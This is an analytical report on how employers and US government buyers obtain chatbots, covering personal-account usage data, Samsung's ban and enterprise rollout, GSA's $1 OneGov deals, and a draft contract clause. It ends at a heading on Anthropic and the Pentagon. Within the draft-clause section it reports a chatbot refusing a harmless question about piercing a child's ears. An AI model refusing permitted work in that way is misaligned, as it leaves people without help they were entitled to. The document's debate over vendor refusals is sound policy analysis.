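Samsung Electronics began allowing staff to use ChatGPT on 11 March 2023. By 30 March a Korean news outlet had reported at least three leaks of company information, according to the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 768*. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) described one employee who uploaded confidential source code to fix a database and another who shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Samsung had approved the tool, so this was not shadow AI. However, OpenAI could train its models on whatever people typed into ChatGPT, and Samsung had no agreement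 with the company that ruled this out.

### What an employer loses

Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 job applications into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a shortlist. If a rejected applicant later complains of discrimination, the employer has no log of what the recruiter asked or what the chatbot answered. The employer can't decide how long the applications stay on OpenAI's servers, and it has no contract to enforce. It did not choose or test the model and will get no notice when OpenAI replaces the model. A recruiter who leaves the firm keeps the account, whereas in a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace OpenAI keeps a former employee's chats for the period set by the employer's retention policy.

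OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* covers training on both personal and company accounts, and the company's guide for administrators, *Data governance and compliance* (2025), explains retention. For Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the consumer terms and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* the commercial ones. In late 2026 the main differences were:

| Account | Training on conversations | Retention | Employer's control |
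|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | None |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Off by default | Indefinite, or a period the employer sets (at least 90 days) | Conversation logs, control of access and features, blocking of personal accounts |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | None |
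| Claude for Work | Off by default | Until someone deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | On Enterprise plans, includes blocking of personal accounts |

On personal accounts, the protection of company data depends on each employee's settings. If 95 percent of a firm's 400 staff turned training off, the other 20 could still be giving the firm's documents to a vendor that may train on them. Even a user who has opted out can accidentally allow training, because clicking thumbs up or thumbs down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. OpenAI asks consumers not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used.

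Cheaper company plans also lack some controls. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API for Enterprise Customers*, only Enterprise customers can use the tool that gives employers time-stamped records of staff conversations. ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, does not let employers set a retention period either.

An employer needs an Enterprise plan to block personal accounts while still allowing company ones. *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes Anthropic's version, in which the employer's network adds a label to each request to Claude and Anthropic refuses any account outside the approved organisation. OpenAI has a similar control. A small firm can block the chatbot's whole website instead, but then nobody at the firm can use it. Small firms face the same problem with single sign-on.

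An Enterprise contract has limits too. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts to and responses from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days on every platform. It says it needs the data for safety reviews. Some customers had negotiated for Anthropic to store nothing, and they apparently have to give that up to use these models. Anthropic put one safety property, the detection of misuse, ahead of another, zero data retention, that these customers had negotiated.

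Employees may prefer a personal account to keep their conversations private from their employer. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service, OpenAI revised its business terms in May 2026 so that administrators can view, export and delete any conversation in their workspace.

### How much work happens in personal accounts

Several organisations have tried to measure the use of personal chatbot accounts at work, and most of them sell tools for controlling it. The security companies Netskope and Harmonic Security, which published *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026), monitor their customers' network or browser traffic. So does LayerX, which Akamai bought before publishing LayerX's data in its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026). BlackFog, another security company, ran a survey, covered in IT Brief's *Shadow AI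 use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

Every figure published in 2026 comes from a company with something to sell. The market research firm IDC, in *Shadow AI* (2025), and MIT's Project NANDA have less to gain from alarming employers, but their data are from 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the MIT findings in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*.

| Source | Data | What it counted | Result |
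|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Customers' traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | People using AI tools at work | 47% used personal accounts, 62% company accounts, 9% both |
| Harmonic Security | Browser monitoring, seven weeks to April 2026 | Minutes in personal accounts | 64.5% were for work |
| Akamai | Browser monitoring, published August 2026 | Workplace AI conversations | 47% used personal identities |
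| BlackFog | Survey of 2,000 staff at UK and US firms with over 500 employees, published January 2026 | Employees | 49% used unapproved tools |
| IDC | Survey in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, April 2025 | Employees | 39% used free tools, 17% paid for their own, 23% used their employer's |
| Project NANDA | Interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, published 2025 | Companies | 40% had bought subscriptions; in over 90%, staff regularly used personal tools |

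Netskope and Akamai both reported 47 percent, but the match is a coincidence because Netskope counted people and Akamai counted conversations. An employee who chats all day in a personal account adds one to Netskope's total and perhaps dozens to Akamai's. Akamai also found that 14.4 percent of the conversations under company email addresses used personal licences. With those included, about 55 percent of all conversations took place outside any company plan.

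Project NANDA's 90 percent is a share of companies, and a company could count towards it even if only a few of its staff used personal accounts. The two NANDA figures together imply that at least half the companies had no subscription of their own but had staff using personal tools. BlackFog's 49 percent includes people who pay for an unapproved tool. Within that 49 percent, 58 percent relied on free versions, which is about 28 percent of everyone surveyed. BlackFog also found that 34 percent of all respondents used the free version of a tool their company had approved. This may matter more to employers, because these staff were on consumer terms even though their employer had chosen the vendor.

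The surveys and the monitoring firms also disagree about how many people use AI at work. In BlackFog's survey, 86 percent used it at least weekly. Akamai put monthly use at just over 30 percent of employees, and Electronics Media gave Netskope's figure as 15 percent. Monitoring misses work that people do on their own phones, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. BlackFog's respondents were probably keener on AI than the average employee.

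If Netskope is right that 15 percent of workers use AI, the 47 percent of those users with personal accounts make up only about 7 percent of all workers. According to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026), the share of AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78 percent a year earlier, but the number of AI users tripled over the same period. For every 100 users in the first year, 78 used personal accounts. A year later there were 300 users, of whom 141 used personal accounts. The number of people using personal accounts therefore rose by about 80 percent, while the number using company accounts rose more than sevenfold, from 25 to 186. All of them worked for organisations that had already bought Netskope's security products, so other employers may have moved to company accounts more slowly.

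Harmonic Security found that work took up 64.5 percent of the time staff spent in personal AI accounts. The title of the company's press release, *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time*, could easily be read to mean that staff do 64 percent of their AI work in personal accounts. *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) used almost the same words.

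The company's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much work happens in personal accounts. Personal matters took up 13.3 percent of all AI minutes, and 45.4 percent of those minutes were on free or paid consumer accounts:

13.3% × 45.4% ≈ 6% of all minutes were personal use on personal accounts

6% × (64.5 ÷ 35.5) ≈ 11% of all minutes were work on personal accounts

All work made up 74.6 percent of minutes, so about 15 percent of work minutes were on personal accounts (11 ÷ 74.6). This ignores conversations that the company's software could not classify. Harmonic Security's chief executive gave a similar figure for personal account use, 12 percent, in late 2025, although that may be a different measure. The share probably varies a lot within a company. Lagonsin reports that legal teams did 81 percent of their AI activity on enterprise plans, compared with 39 percent for sales and marketing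 teams and 18 percent for operations teams.

Nearly half of personal use (45.6 percent) took place on enterprise plans, where an employer may be able to read it. An employee who asks the company chatbot about a medical problem has less privacy than one who asks at home on a free account.

Harmonic Security could see only browsers on company-managed devices or those with its software installed. Its data leaves out uses such as planning a holiday on a personal phone, so 64.5 percent overstates the share of these accounts' total use that is for work.

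### Why work is a smaller share of ChatGPT requests

OpenAI can see how people use personal ChatGPT accounts wherever they are, and it finds that a much smaller share of that use is for work. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that work made up 51.6 percent of consumer requests in July 2024 and 32.2 percent in September 2026. An automated classifier sorted a million messages a month from adult users. By September, work accounted for about a quarter of requests on the Free plan and 42 percent on Go. Some of these users are self-employed, so they have no employer's rules to break.

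OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out Enterprise accounts, so the decline could mean that people had moved their work to company plans or that personal use had grown faster than work use. It helps to separate the two with some arithmetic, starting from 100 requests in July 2024, of which 51.6 were for work and 48.4 were not.

If personal use stayed the same and work moved elsewhere, work requests would have to fall to 23 to make up 32.2 percent of the total, which would drop 29 percent to about 71. If work requests stayed the same, personal requests would have to rise to about 109 to give the same share, and the total would be 160.

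ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in September 2025 to more than 1.2 billion by October 2026, a rise of over 70 percent in the last 13 months alone. Unless each person now sends far fewer messages, total requests have grown by more than the 60 percent in the second example, so work requests on consumer accounts have increased. If total requests only doubled over the 27 months, work requests would have risen by a quarter, from 51.6 to 64.4.

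Growth in personal use is therefore the main explanation. Some work may also have moved to company plans, because work on consumer accounts grew but might have grown faster without such a move. Netskope's data suggests this too, and OpenAI has described its enterprise business as "now surpassing consumer". The figures also exclude Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who switched to Codex would drop out of the count even if they kept their personal subscription. To measure the move to company plans properly, OpenAI would have to follow the same workers before and after their employers bought a plan.

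People probably do more work on their personal ChatGPT accounts than they did in 2024, even though work is now a smaller share of what they use those accounts for. Employers therefore can't expect the problem to fade just because that share has fallen.

### Samsung's ban and its later purchase

An employer that discovers employees using personal chatbot accounts can ban the accounts, block them, tolerate them or buy its own plan. Samsung has tried most of these options.

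After the leaks in March 2023, Samsung limited each ChatGPT question to 1,024 bytes, Dark Reading reported. That is about 170 words of English, too short for a meeting transcript but long enough for a password or a piece of code. Employees could also send several questions in a row.

On 1 May 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on its computers, phones and internal networks. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the company feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users. Samsung threatened to dismiss anyone who broke the rules. But on personal devices it could only ask staff not to enter company information, and would have had little way of knowing whether they complied. The company called the ban temporary and developed its own AI system, Gauss.

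Blocking works better for obscure tools than for popular ones. Netskope found that 90 percent of organisations blocked at least some AI apps. The number of apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number used in the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Blocking ChatGPT is harder to sustain, because many employees want it for legitimate work. Tolerating personal accounts costs the employer nothing at first but provides none of the protections in a company plan. In BlackFog's survey, 21 percent of staff thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time.

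The bans and restrictions of 2023 may still have led OpenAI to offer better data terms. Several Wall Street banks had banned or restricted ChatGPT in February, and Italy's government temporarily blocked it over its handling of personal data. In late April, Gordon reported, OpenAI said that individuals would be able to opt out of training and that business subscribers would be opted out automatically. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August. Samsung's ban came too late to have caused the April announcement, but news of its leaks had been public for weeks. The consumer opt-out was probably more a response to Italy's block. The business default probably owed more to employers' concerns, since OpenAI wanted to sell to companies like these and would have struggled to do so while training on their confidential data.

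Samsung became a customer three years later. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* reported that 2,500 employees tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in April and May 2026 and told the company which they preferred. Digital Today added that staff would get access only after security training. Han's *SamsungElectronics Completes Rollout of 'OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Enterprise Versions'* (2026) reported that the division that makes phones and appliances introduced the enterprise versions of all three on 12 June. The day before, Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) noted that the chip division had not yet set a date. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) called the deployment one of its largest and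 said it would cover all of Samsung's staff in Korea.

Buying from three vendors gives Samsung more leverage than buying from one, because staff who already use all three products would need little retraining if the company dropped one. Samsung is an unusual customer, though. Few small firms could afford three subscriptions for every employee, and Samsung also supplies memory chips to OpenAI.

There is no public sign that Samsung used this leverage to win a new protection. OpenAI sells the features listed in its announcement, such as data protection and access management, to other Enterprise customers too. Samsung cited productivity and choice for its staff as reasons for the purchase, and did not mention unapproved use.

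### Whether staff habits decide the vendor

OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* supports the view that people form the habit of using chatbots before their employers buy them. The company wrote of ChatGPT that people "ported it from their personal lives into their jobs". Project NANDA found that employees used to personal tools became less tolerant of their company's more rigid ones. These habits can also continue after the company buys a tool, as with the third of BlackFog's respondents who used free versions of approved tools.

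Some use of personal accounts at work is due to convenience more than loyalty to a vendor. A personal account is often already open, with the user's past chats in it. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* attributed the problem to clumsy company logins and recommended single sign-on. In October 2026 OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts on a phone, which makes it easier to open the company account for work, though users can just as easily stay in the personal one.

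Netskope found that ChatGPT was in use at 77 percent of organisations in 2025, but Gemini had risen from 46 to 69 percent within a year and Microsoft 365 Copilot had reached 52 percent. If employees' habits alone decided the choice, most companies would use a single vendor, usually OpenAI. Copilot comes with office software that many companies already buy, so an existing contract can matter as much as what employees use at home. Habits may still decide which products a company considers. Samsung tested the three best-known chatbots, and a little-known vendor with better audit logs would have struggled to get into that trial.

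There is fairly good evidence that unapproved use leads companies to buy better protection, at least for data. Company accounts grew much faster than personal ones among Netskope's customers, and company plans have stronger terms. It is harder to show that unapproved use caused the purchases, since companies also buy AI because they expect it to save money. Employers have also mostly used their leverage to protect their own information. None of these sources describes an employer demanding better refusals or crisis referral, and OpenAI still trains on free users' conversations unless they opt out.

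Smaller employers get less even when they pay. TechRadar put ChatGPT Business at $20 to $25 per user a month. At the higher price, a firm with 400 staff would pay $120,000 a year. If a rejected applicant complained about the recruiter's shortlist, the firm still could not use OpenAI's compliance tool to retrieve the conversation.

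## One-dollar chatbots for US federal agencies

A small employer has little leverage over a chatbot vendor because it spends so little. The US federal government should have much more, because it spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology and can write its own contract terms. In August 2025, however, it began buying chatbots at prices close to zero.

### The August 2025 deals

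The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. In April 2025 it launched OneGov, a strategy of bargaining with software companies as if the whole government were a single customer, according to Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026).

On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1, regardless of how many staff it had. GSA soon added Claude at the same price and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. It listed Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency. A year later, GSA's *OneGov IT* gave Claude's price as $1 per user. An agency with 10,000 staff would then pay $10,000, which is still very little for software on that scale.

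GSA (2026) said in September that the AI deals had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Many of those employees may never have opened a chatbot. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May, and that OpenAI counted over 1 million government users, including state and city users.

These employees had better protection than people on a free tier. OpenAI promised in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* not to train its models on what they typed or on the answers. Carahsoft, which resells ChatGPT to the government, advertised storage within the United States and detailed administrator controls in *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* and its purchase guide. An agency that paid $1 therefore got much of what Samsung later paid for. Critics worried more about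 what would happen when the $1 price expired after a year.

### The bid protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells AI tools to organisations, challenged the ChatGPT deal on 15 August 2025 before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts. Ask Sage argued that an unlimited licence for $1 was not a normal commercial price and would lock agencies in, preventing other companies from competing fairly later. It also said that ChatGPT failed to meet federal security requirements. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the company also protested against the Claude deal, and then against the Gemini deal on much the same grounds.

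GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) dismissed the ChatGPT protest on 18 December without deciding whether any of these complaints was right. GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract with Carahsoft rather than signing a new contract with OpenAI. The Carahsoft contract had included ChatGPT since June 2024 and also covered products from more than 300 other companies. GAO does not usually review changes to an awarded contract unless they go beyond its original scope, and only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can raise that objection. Ask Sage sold its own product through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier with no right to protest.

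GAO's ruling on Claude was almost identical, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, responded that nearly free services without clear long-term prices would lock agencies in.

The rulings do not settle whether the $1 price is legal. They also suggest that few of OpenAI's competitors could challenge such a deal through GAO, since software companies often sell to the government through resellers.

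### Bidding low to recover the loss later

Ask Sage feared what the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, calls "buying in." Under FAR 3.501, a vendor is buying in if it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later, either by raising the contract amount after winning or by charging inflated prices in follow-on contracts.

Under the rule, vendors may bid low, but the official in charge of the contract must stop them from recovering their losses through contract changes or through follow-on contracts in which the government examines the vendor's costs. The rule also recommends that the government get a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical, such as a multi-year contract or options to buy more at fixed prices.

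A dollar clearly doesn't cover the computing power that a large department uses in a year. But proving that OpenAI was buying in would also require evidence that it expected to charge inflated prices later. Giving away a trial and then charging the ordinary price is normal for a freemium business. The safeguard against inflated follow-on prices is weak here because the government usually buys commercial software at market prices without examining the vendor's costs.

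The advice about price commitments fits the chatbot deals better, and GSA did not follow it in 2025. As the deals neared their end, Carahsoft said on its Gemini page that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and on its ChatGPT page that the price would depend on the number of users. FedScoop found no renewal terms for Claude. An agency that signed up for $1 could not easily work out what the second year would cost.

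### Tillipman's argument and GSA's reply

Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued against the deals in a March 2026 paper. Her first argument is that a nominal price makes the purchase look exciting and low-risk, so an agency has little reason to study what the tool will cost over its lifetime.

Employees then build the chatbot into their routines, and the agency gradually loses some of its ability to do the work another way. When the promotion ends, the agency must weigh the disruption of changing those routines as well as the price of a competing product. The vendor knows this and can bargain harder than it could a year earlier. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. She advised agencies to use the promotional period to secure terms and build the capacity to walk away.

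Tillipman accepts that the deals may not technically lock an agency into one product. She is more concerned about lock-in through users' habits, and told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. Removing a familiar tool could also drive staff to shadow AI, meaning tools their agency has not approved. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cited, 27 percent of government professionals admitted using shadow AI.

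The argument resembles the earlier example of the 400-person firm whose staff had spent a year using one vendor's free version, except that the firm's employees formed the habit without telling anyone, while federal agencies arranged for their employees to use the chatbots.

GSA officials reply that agencies had poor leverage before OneGov. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, told the same webinar that when agencies buy separately they get different terms for the same software, and "we ultimately end up losing leverage." A vendor can more easily ignore a complaint from one small agency than one from a negotiator acting for all of them.

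GSA also presents the deals as trials. Stanton said in September 2026 that agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. According to GSA's FAQ, OneGov does not create lock-in because agencies choose their own products and must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. GSA also says it sets up the agreements through competitive processes, which is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT deal, which GSA made by changing a reseller's price list.

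The trial argument is stronger. At the original prices, an agency could have had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for $2.47 in total. As at Samsung, staff who had used all three could have switched between them more easily, and the agency would have known which worked best. GSA's *Buy SI* (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results. But a flat price per agency gives no financial reason to start small, because ten users cost the same as 10,000.

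### The renewals of autumn 2026

The three deals were due to end on 30 September 2026. In mid-August a GSA official said that some companies had agreed to extensions and others were preparing new offers, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). GSA did not publish renewal prices until September.

OpenAI's new deal came first, on 10 September, and runs for 27 months from 1 October. Government customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. They get 50 percent off the token price, with no minimum spend or platform fee. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user a month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. States, cities and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which extends the offer to about 23 million people.

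Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) found further terms on GSA's website, including "most-favored pricing protections", which normally entitle a customer to prices as good as the vendor gives comparable customers. OpenAI must also give GSA data on use and savings, and the two will review progress after a year.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October, despite its legal battle with the Pentagon, it agreed to a 40 percent discount on tokens, again with no minimum spend. GSA lists that discount as available until January 2029. Google extended its $0.47 price to 15 November (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*), and GSA now lists that price as available until February 2027.

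### What an agency of 10,000 would pay

The discounts apply to token prices, so an agency's bill depends on how much its staff use the chatbot. Suppose that half of an agency's 10,000 employees use one, and that each gets through $20 worth of tokens a month before any discount. At full price that comes to:

5,000 × $20 × 12 = $1.2 million a year

Real use could be much higher or lower, and a given task may need more tokens with one vendor than with another. On these assumptions the offers compare as follows:

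| Offer | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first year | $1 |
| Claude, first year | $1, or $10,000 if all staff have access at $1 per user |
| Gemini, until February 2027 | $0.47 |
| ChatGPT, from October 2026 | $600,000 a year |
| Claude, from late October 2026 | $720,000 a year |
| ChatGPT with no discount and the $15 fee for all staff | $3 million a year |

A few heavy users could raise the total considerably. If 500 programmers each used $500 worth of tokens a month, they would add $1.5 million a year to the ChatGPT bill after the discount, more than twice the cost of everyone else. Wilkinson quotes Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester, who warned that a small group of "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of costs. Another analyst firm, Gartner, complained that vendors do not explain clearly how they count and bill tokens.

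The agency could switch to Gemini to avoid the bill. Retraining 5,000 users for three hours each, at $50 an hour, would cost $750,000. If the agency switched on 1 December 2026, it would save at most $150,000 ($50,000 a month for three months) before Google's offer ended, so it would lose money. If Google had committed to its price until the end of 2028, the agency would save $1.25 million, more than the cost of retraining. Because Google has extended the offer only for short periods, the offer puts less pressure on OpenAI than its price suggests.

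The same $750,000 also limits what the agency can demand on safety, as switching costs did for the 400-person firm that wanted audit logs.

### How far the renewals support Tillipman

Prices rose steeply, as Tillipman expected, but nobody thought the $1 price would last. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had predicted in December 2025 that renewal prices would reflect actual use. The increase alone doesn't show that agencies had lost leverage, because they might have been offered the same terms without a year of dependence.

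Some details support this. Anthropic's new terms came days before its old offer expired, which left agencies little time to compare alternatives. Under metered billing, agencies also pay more if use grows, and Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) said that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies had risen about 20-fold in a year. GSA also fixed a discount rather than a price. It called OpenAI's offer "stable, discounted pricing", but if OpenAI doubled its token prices, the agency in the example would pay $1.2 million instead of $600,000. The most-favoured pricing term would help only if other customers got a better deal.

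Other details count against Tillipman's argument. A vendor that was sure of its customers would have less reason to halve its price for 27 months, waive the licence fee and let them stop paying at any time. Competition probably helped agencies get these terms, since Google, xAI and Perplexity were all still offering chatbots for less than 50 cents per agency. The new deals are also closer in length to what FAR 3.501 advises than the original deals were, though the longer terms would have been more useful to agencies before their staff formed habits. MeriTalk (2026) reported that GSA had been working since 2025 on how to keep costs from creeping up after short-term discounts, partly by making some deals longer than a year.

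It is hard to judge whether 50 percent is a good discount. GSA advertises savings of 70 to 90 percent on other software through OneGov, but list prices for different products aren't comparable, and OpenAI's discounts for its largest corporate customers are private. The renewals show that agencies still had some power over price, but they provide little evidence about whether agencies could make a vendor change a safety property, which GSA tried to do separately.

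### The proposed contract clause

On 6 March 2026 GSA published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for its contracts involving AI. It planned to add the clause to its main purchasing programme. After industry objected, it delayed the change and extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

Many terms in the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have protected the government as a customer. Vendors could not train models on government data. They had to limit and log any human access to it, delete it when the contract ended and let agencies export it in a form another system could read. They had to report security incidents within 72 hours and make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new model before withdrawing the old one.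 Agencies could run their own tests of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness at any time, and stop using it until the vendor fixed a problem. The hospital in the report's first example would want most of these terms.

The draft also gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models to comply, so the ban on refusals seems to have been aimed at the rules and filters that a company places around a model. But refusing dangerous requests is part of a model's safety. The draft also required vendors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails, which include some of the protections that GSA was asking them to switch off.

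Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, distinguished governance from control. She supported testing rights, the ability to leave and limits on the use of government data, and called a customer's demands for these governance. She thought GSA moved into control when it tried to dictate how a vendor runs its own product.

Tillipman also pointed out that companies block some answers because the model is unreliable. If a vendor stopped its chatbot from recommending drug doses for this reason, a government hospital could have used the March draft to get the block removed. The draft also required truthful answers, and it did not settle who would pay if a patient received the wrong dose. Some refusals are merely overcautious, as when ChatGPT declined to tell Tillipman whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears.

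Groups that usually want different things from AI policy objected to the licence. The advocacy group ARI expressed "grave concerns" about it in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026). The trade association NetChoice (2026) urged GSA to narrow the licence and protect developers' innovations. GSA did not include the clause in the advance notice of its June contract update, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

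GSA issued a revised version for comment in June. The law firm Crowell & Moring compared the two in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The new clause applies only when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data. It leaves out models built into common products such as word processors. The main changes were:

| Subject | March draft | June revision |
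|---|---|---|
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes in the contract, using commercially available features |
| Refusals under a vendor's own policies | Banned | Crowell & Moring's comparison mentions no ban |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Required; names diversity, equity and inclusion as a "dogma" | Required, without that reference |
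| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for models under US control |
| Vendor's trade secrets | No express protection | Protected |

The narrower licence, which would let the government use only the features that a vendor sells commercially, would give it a weaker basis for demanding a version without the usual refusals and other safeguards. The "unbiased AI" principles still give the government some influence over what a model says. They require truthfulness and ban manipulation in favour of ideological dogmas, and people disagree about what counts as a dogma.

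Industry groups still objected. In August the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) argued that most contractors build on somebody else's model and cannot force its developer to comply. If a small company sold an agency a document search tool that runs on Claude, the clause would make that company answerable for data handling, logs and bias monitoring that only Anthropic can change. The coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors when a model's developer refuses to cooperate. Its members have an interest in lighter duties, but the problem they describe is real. A government contract may bind the reseller or software firm that signs it and still have little effect on the company that trained the model.

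The coalition also said that contractors could not stop commercial providers from having people review conversations. Restricting this review would protect confidential government data but could also hinder safety work. A government-wide limit on retention and human review might force Anthropic to choose between federal sales and its 30-day storage of conversations for safety reviews.

The clause was still a proposal when its comment period closed on 3 August 2026, the last documented step. GSA announced in September that OpenAI's new deal incorporates "GSA’s AI terms and conditions to help safeguard government data". The announcement doesn't reproduce those terms or identify them as the proposed clause. Their stated purpose suggests that they include the data protections, but the announcement doesn't mention refusals or a licence for any lawful purpose. The confirmed terms of the deal therefore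 mostly concern price, access and reporting to GSA.

The clause shows that a powerful buyer may use its leverage to weaken a safety property. GSA asked for stronger data protection and fewer refusals in the same document, then backed down on the licence after companies and advocates objected. The companies may have found it easier to resist because the near-free deals brought in almost no revenue. Tillipman also noted that federal contracts bring in only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' commercial revenue.

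### How cheap tools bypass review in seven cities

Some cities don't even know which AI tools their staff are using. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases or technology policy in seven US cities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, before the OneGov chatbot deals.

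A large purchase usually began with a public call for proposals. In one city, staff scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. Lawyers and technology specialists could also examine the product, and the city negotiated a contract. For purchases below a certain price, the city could skip the competition and the contract negotiation. An employee could pay with a city purchasing card, and the city accepted the vendor's standard terms.

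A procurement director told the researchers that cities set these limits to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. That approach makes some sense for office furniture but works badly for chatbots, because even a free one can leak residents' records or give wrong advice about benefits. In one of the cities, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get people's consent to data collection. An official there worried that such tools could expose residents' information or confidential city business.

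In some cities, the technology department learned about cheap purchases only afterwards, if at all. Another city sent everything involving a vendor, including donations, through central review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could cover a free tool even when the purchasing rules did not.

Federal agencies using OneGov face more checks than an employee with a purchasing card, even when the price is $1. GSA requires cloud services to have, or be seeking, authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. It also tells agencies to involve their security and privacy officers. However, a security authorisation does not establish whether a chatbot gives good answers, and a $1 order is far too small to attract the scrutiny that agencies give a multimillion-dollar purchase.

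Johnson and colleagues show how a low price can remove a chance to ask about safety. They found the cities through professional contacts, and the sample leaned towards large ones, so they can't show how often this happens across the country. They also can't show whether residents suffer more harm as a result. The interviews also show that paying more does not guarantee a careful review. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Several employees regretted the contracts they had negotiated, because the problems appeared only after the system was in use.

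Some cities have started sending vendors a questionnaire written by the GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments. It covers what data the vendor used to train a model, how the vendor tested it and how well it performed. The answers can help a city compare products, and participants said that vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it. But a city has only the vendor's word for these answers, and Zoom's customers believed a false claim about encryption for years. Cities attach the questions to formal calls for proposals, so the vendor doesn't receive them when an employee starts using a free chatbot.

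## The Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott of 2026

GSA's draft clause would have extended to civilian agencies a policy that the Pentagon had adopted two months earlier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War), issued a memo on AI strategy. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reproduces the main passage, in which Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A usage policy lists what a vendor's customers may not do with its model. In the section's heading, according to Defense One (2026), Hegseth called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

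### Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain designation

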